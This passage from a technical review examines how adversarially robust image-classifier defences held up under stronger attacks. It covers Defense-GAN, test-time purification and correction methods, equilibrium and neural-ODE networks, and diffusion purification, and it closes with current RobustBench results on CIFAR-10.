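The published results looked excellent. On MNIST, under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, one classifier's accuracy was 98.8% with the defence and 21.7% without it. Under the C&W attack, the figures were 98.9% and 14.1%. On Fashion-MNIST under FGSM, accuracy was 87.9% with the defence and 10.2% without it.

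Samangouei and colleagues argued that the loop itself protects the classifier, because an attacker has to unroll every step of the search. They cited accuracy under FGSM, which rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200. But more steps also raised accuracy on clean images, so better reconstruction could explain at least part of the rise. In their black-box test, accuracy under attack fell again once the search ran past a certain number of steps. They explained that a long search starts to reproduce the perturbation too, as the small linear network did when it ran for 100 iterations.

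Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA to cut Defense-GAN's accuracy from a claimed 96% to 55%. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, then cut it to 3% with the same budget and settings, and to 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended. (The paper first appeared in 2017, and a later version added this attack.)

Their attack searches directly for a latent code $\hat z$ whose image $G(\hat z)$ lies within the budget around the test image and is misclassified. The gradient passes only through the generator and the classifier, not through the defence's 200 steps. The attacker averages the loss over small random disturbances of $G(\hat z)$, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT), so that the attack tolerates small errors in the defence's search. The attacker then submits $G(\hat z)$. Since the generator can already produce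 this image, the defence has nothing to remove, and if its search succeeds, it returns roughly the same image with the same wrong label.

The constraint, as printed in the paper, allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to about 4.0, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.14. That is a large change for MNIST, but an FGSM perturbation at 0.3, which Defense-GAN had claimed to withstand, can have an L2 length of up to 8.4.

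The result contradicts the assumption that adversarial perturbations push images off the manifold of clean images, at least for the manifold this generator had learned. It also means that an attacker who knows where a loop will end up may not need the loop's gradient.

The generator was more useful in training. Jalal and colleagues used it to find pairs of similar images that the classifier labelled differently, and trained the classifier on these along with ordinary adversarial examples. The resulting classifier, which runs no search at test time, reached 96.26% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with an L2 budget of 1.5, compared with 91.88% for TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training.

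### Comparing the image with a model of each class

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) also describes a defence that optimises at test time, but it uses the generative model itself as the classifier. The model learns a separate distribution of images for each digit. It then searches for the version of each digit that best explains the test image, and picks the digit with the best explanation. This method is called analysis by synthesis.

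Defense-GAN reconstructs an image without regard to its class and leaves the decision to a fragile classifier. Schott and colleagues' design has no such classifier and instead compares how well the image fits a model of each class. To get an 8 classified as a 3, an attacker has to make the image fit the model of threes better than the model of eights, which tends to require a visible change.

"Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST" derives bounds on its model's robustness and tests the model with attacks that use gradients, transferred images, or only the model's scores or decisions. It adds an attack designed around the model's structure and another that changes as few pixels as possible. The paper reports state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST under the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms, and finds that most adversarial examples moved strongly towards the perceptual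 boundary between the original digit and the one the model mistook it for. The designers ran these attacks themselves, but they tried much harder to break their model than Samangouei and colleagues did to break theirs. The result covers only MNIST, where simple models can describe each class well.

CNN-F does not explain the image separately under each class, so the protection in Schott and colleagues' design does not carry over automatically.

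### Nine defences that optimise at test time

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) carried out the broadest re-examination, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They attacked nine recent defences that change the image, the network's activity or the model separately for each input, using a method suited to each defence. They also attacked each static model, which is the same classifier without the test-time procedure. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, except those in the second row, where it is 2/255.

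| What the defence does at test time | Static model | Defence, as first tested | Defence, stronger attack | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a continuous-time layer | 53.9% | 57.76% | 52.2% | 2× |
| Corrects inner activations towards a reconstruction | 0.0% | 34.5% | 5.6% | 59× |
| Alters the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 63.0% | 65.70% | 61.0% | 46× |
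| Alters the image to raise confidence in the first answer | 66.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Alters the image until two distorted copies get similar outputs | 0.0% | 51.02% | 3.7% | 518× |
| Takes one step towards images that a second network judges clean | 7.7% | 65.07% | 12.6% | 4× |
| Takes ten steps towards images that a second network judges clean | 49.3% | 52.65% | 43.8% | 40× |
| Alters the image to satisfy a self-supervised objective, over 40 steps | 59.4% | 63.83% | 58.4% | 407× |
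| Adds noise, then removes it with a learned generative model | 0.0% | 69.71% | 33.7% | 176× |

Five of the static models were already robust without a test-time procedure. In their first tests, these procedures appeared to add between 2.7 and 12.6 points. Under the stronger attacks, none of them improved robustness, and four slightly reduced it.

The defence in the second row is the most similar to Predify. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2021 under the name closed-loop control. They assumed that a perturbation corrupts a network's activity more with each layer. Their method adds an offset to each layer's activity and adjusts all the offsets by gradient descent to bring each layer's activity closer to a simplified reconstruction of itself. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

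Chen and colleagues attacked only the underlying classifier and reported 50% robust accuracy. They argued that attacking the whole defence was infeasible because its gradient was too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence on their own ResNet-20, since no trained model was available, and repeated the original test. They measured 34.5%, the figure in the table.

They then ran the defence on the current image at every attack step, held the resulting offsets fixed, and took the gradient of the final forward pass. This gradient ignores how the image affects the offsets, but it is computed from the corrected activity rather than the first pass. The same 20 steps of PGD now reduced accuracy to 9.5%. AutoPGD (APGD), the version of PGD in AutoAttack that sets its own step size, reduced it to 5.6%.

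An incomplete gradient was enough to break this defence, but in the constructed two-number network an incomplete gradient pointed the wrong way. An attacker can't know beforehand which case applies, so they have to try both the complete and the incomplete gradient.

Croce and colleagues used a different attack on the defence in the fifth row. They averaged the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images from the purification, which pushes every stage towards a wrong answer. With 1,000 attack steps, accuracy fell to 3.7%. The original evaluation had used images made with FGSM on the static model, and FGSM often did more damage there than PGD, which is a warning sign.

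The defence in the third row runs for 20 steps. Attacks built on a 5-step version left it with 61.1% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for attacks on the static classifier. As with repeated JPEG compression, attackers could use a short version of the loop as a good substitute for the long one.

The defence in the fourth row can't work even in principle. It moves the image so that the classifier becomes more confident in its first answer. Apart from numerical accidents, this leaves the answer unchanged, so any apparent gain must come from making the attack's gradients less useful. Under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence. The toy version of CNN-F behaved the same way when its feedback strengthened the wrong first guess. In the real CNN-F, feedback does change some answers, so this argument doesn't show that it can't work.

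Outside CIFAR-10, one defence kept part of its benefit. Taking ten steps towards "clean" images raised accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, from 10.5% to 29.1% under a direct attack, though a longer attack with more restarts reduced that to 25.0%. However, the static model was weak, and Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can exceed 40% on the same task.

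### Networks that settle to a fixed point

A deep equilibrium model applies one layer repeatedly until its output stops changing, so its final activity satisfies $h^* = F(h^*, x)$. A numerical solver finds this fixed point. Researchers expected these networks to resist small perturbations because activity near a stable fixed point returns to it after a small disturbance. According to Mansingh and colleagues, observations have contradicted this expectation.

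Stability protects a network against disturbances of its activity, but an attacker changes the image, which can move the fixed point. Suppose each iteration computes $h \leftarrow 0.5h + x$. With $x = 1$ the activity settles at 2, and it returns to 2 if something pushes it to 2.3. With $x = 1.1$ it settles just as reliably at 2.2. In Predify, too, the altered image enters at every iteration.

Mansingh and colleagues add that earlier robustness tests of equilibrium models relied on approximate gradients, which raised concerns about obfuscation. The work they cite on this point includes *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (2023), in which Yang, Pang and Liu studied attacks on these models.

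Mansingh and colleagues conclude that equilibrium models are not robust on their own, so designers usually add adversarial training. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, found that ordinary adversarial training left the states before the fixed point poorly controlled, with uncertain predictions. They progressively updated the input during the iterations and trained on the loss at randomly chosen intermediate states. They report that their models beat strong conventional networks. They measured this gain themselves, and it comes on top of adversarial training, but it suggests that supervising intermediate iterations, as CNN-F's training does, is worthwhile.

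Some equilibrium networks offer a guarantee that does not depend on any attack. Suppose that a change in the activity changes $F$ by at most $c$ times as much, with $c$ below 1, and that a change in the image changes $F$ by at most $b$ times as much. For two images $x$ and $x'$ with fixed points $h^*$ and $h'^*$,

$$\lVert h^* - h'^* \rVert \le c\,\lVert h^* - h'^* \rVert + b\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lVert h^* - h'^* \rVert \le \frac{b}{1-c}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

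In the one-number example $c = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, so the fixed point can move at most twice as far as the input, and it moved exactly that far. An attack cannot exceed this bound by using a better gradient, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. A perturbation of 8/255 on every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 1.74, so with these constants the activity could move by almost 3.5. If each unit of movement can reduce the winning class's lead by one, the guarantee covers only images where that lead exceeds 3.5.

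Provable robustness can lower clean accuracy, as one feedforward network from 2020 on RobustBench illustrates. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%. Its proven robust accuracy at 8/255 is 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is only 0.4 percentage points higher, at 32.64%.

### Continuous-time networks

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, replaces a stack of layers with a rule for how activity changes over time. A solver follows the rule in many small steps up to a chosen time. Designers have tried to make these networks robust by constraining the rule so that disturbances die out. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) suggests that obfuscated gradients might explain their robustness instead. Many solvers choose their step sizes based on the activity, and a gradient that leaves out this choice describes a slightly different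 computation from the one the network ran.

The continuous-time layer in the first row of the table is a neural ODE called SODEF, which Kang and colleagues placed on top of the features of an adversarially trained classifier. They reported 57.76% robust accuracy, compared with 53.69% for the classifier alone. They ran AutoAttack on the complete model and also tested it on images that AutoAttack had generated against the classifier.

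The transfer test was flawed because AutoAttack's standard code returns the original image when it fails to fool a model. The classifier was already robust, so most of the "adversarial" images that Kang and colleagues transferred were clean. Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD on the classifier and kept the images with the highest loss, whether or not they had fooled it. This reduced SODEF's accuracy to 52.2%, below the classifier's own 53.9%, without needing a gradient through the solver.

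A larger version gave the same result. Its underlying classifier had 66.56% robust accuracy, and Kang and colleagues reported 71.28% after adding SODEF. The transferred APGD images reduced that to 65.02%, and accuracy was 64.20% when an image counted as lost if either attack fooled the network.

### Purification with diffusion models

The generative model in the table's last row is an early relative of diffusion purification. Yoon and colleagues added noise to the image, removed it in 10 steps with a learned denoiser, repeated this 10 times and averaged the classifier's outputs. The strongest attack in their evaluation computed gradients as if purification left the image unchanged, and it reduced accuracy to 69.71%. Croce and colleagues pointed out that ordinary backpropagation could compute the gradient through all the purification steps. They ran 10 steps of APGD, averaging each gradient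 over 200 random runs, and accuracy fell to 33.7%.

That is a large drop, but the static classifier scored 0.0%, so a substantial benefit remained. The remaining accuracy is well below what good adversarial training achieves, and because the attack was short, more steps might have reduced it further.

Nie and colleagues followed in 2022 with DiffPure, which adds a controlled amount of noise to the image, enough to mask much of the perturbation. It then runs a diffusion model's reverse process for dozens of steps to remove the noise. Storing every step for an exact gradient would have required too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards in time instead. They combined this with averaging over the random noise and evaluated the defence with AutoAttack.

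*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), by Lee and Kim, questioned this test because the numerical solver limits the accuracy of the adjoint gradient, and because nobody had systematically compared attacks that use the full gradient. Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate attack that approximates the gradient of the reverse process more closely. In the same year, Chen and colleagues computed the full gradient directly using gradient checkpointing.

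Even these improvements left room for doubt. *ADBM* (2024) judges the adjoint attack flawed and the two later ones still insufficient. The paper also reports how a diffusion purifier's accuracy on attacked images at 8/255 changes with the number of noising steps:

| Noising steps | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.38% | 91.21% | 91.01% | 89.84% | 89.45% | 87.89% |
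| Robust accuracy | 42.16% | 43.75% | 44.53% | 47.85% | 48.43% | 49.02% |

Here 50 extra steps did improve robust accuracy, by 6.9 points, but they lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points. We would expect this if the noise removes part of the perturbation along with some of the detail the classifier needs.

Randomness makes such defences harder to attack, though perhaps by less than it seems. In the table's eighth row, fixing the random numbers lowered robust accuracy from 58.4% to 56.4%. Samangouei and colleagues gave their attacker Defense-GAN's random starting codes and saw little change. A purifier that adds a lot of noise is a different case, because the noise itself does some of the cleaning. Averaging over many runs gives the attacker a useful gradient but doesn't cancel that effect.

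### How far the comparison reaches

The defences that kept a substantial part of their accuracy had adversarially trained weights, a strong generative model with heavy random noise, a separate generative model for each class, or a proven bound. Classifiers with ordinary weights and a short correction procedure kept very little. Predify's classifiers have ordinary weights, while the best-performing CNN-F was adversarially trained.

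The relevant comparison for CNN-F is with the five robust static models in Croce and colleagues' study, where the gains that vanished were in the same range as CNN-F's reported 6.6 points over a plain CNN. But the procedures in that study were added to finished classifiers, so the attacker could fall back on the static model, which was also a natural baseline. CNN-F has no such static model because it was trained with the feedback running. Its weights might be more robust than the plain CNN's even if feedback did not help at test time. Huang and colleagues also attacked the complete network, which several of the nine original evaluations had not done properly.

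Predify claimed much less robustness, so a stronger attack could remove less of it. Closed-loop control's fall from 34.5% to 5.6% is directly relevant, because both methods keep the classifier frozen and pull its inner activity towards a reconstruction. However, Predify's trained decoders exert only a weak pull, whereas closed-loop control is stronger and optimises its offsets afresh for each image.

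Long loops and compute-heavy gradients don't justify weak tests of CNN-F or Predify. CNN-F uses two rounds of feedback on CIFAR-10 and Predify uses 15 iterations, while Defense-GAN runs 2,000 gradient steps per image. Neither CNN-F nor Predify uses random numbers, so an attacker doesn't have to average over hundreds of runs. CNN-F's switches remain difficult to attack, and a longer unrolling doesn't fix that.

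The latent-space attack on Defense-GAN is harder to apply to Predify and CNN-F because it relies on a generator that can produce whole images and a classifier that sees only those images. Predify keeps feeding in the original image, and CNN-F generates features instead of a replacement image. An equivalent attack would look for an image, within the perturbation budget, whose features already agree with the feedback for a wrong class. Nobody has shown that such images are common at 8/255. The other techniques transfer more directly. An attacker could freeze the feedback after the last iteration and differentiate the final pass, average the gradients of the class scores over all iterations, or build the attack on a network with fewer iterations.

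### The current best figure for CIFAR-10

As of 2 April 2026, the best robust accuracy that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, from a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues presented at ICML 2024. The model was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images and has a clean accuracy of 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

MeanSparse, which adds an operation to that same network after training, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and this higher number is sometimes given instead. *VanillaBench* ranks it as the most robust of 98 models on this benchmark in July 2026. RobustBench ranks it second, because APGD with BPDA lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.
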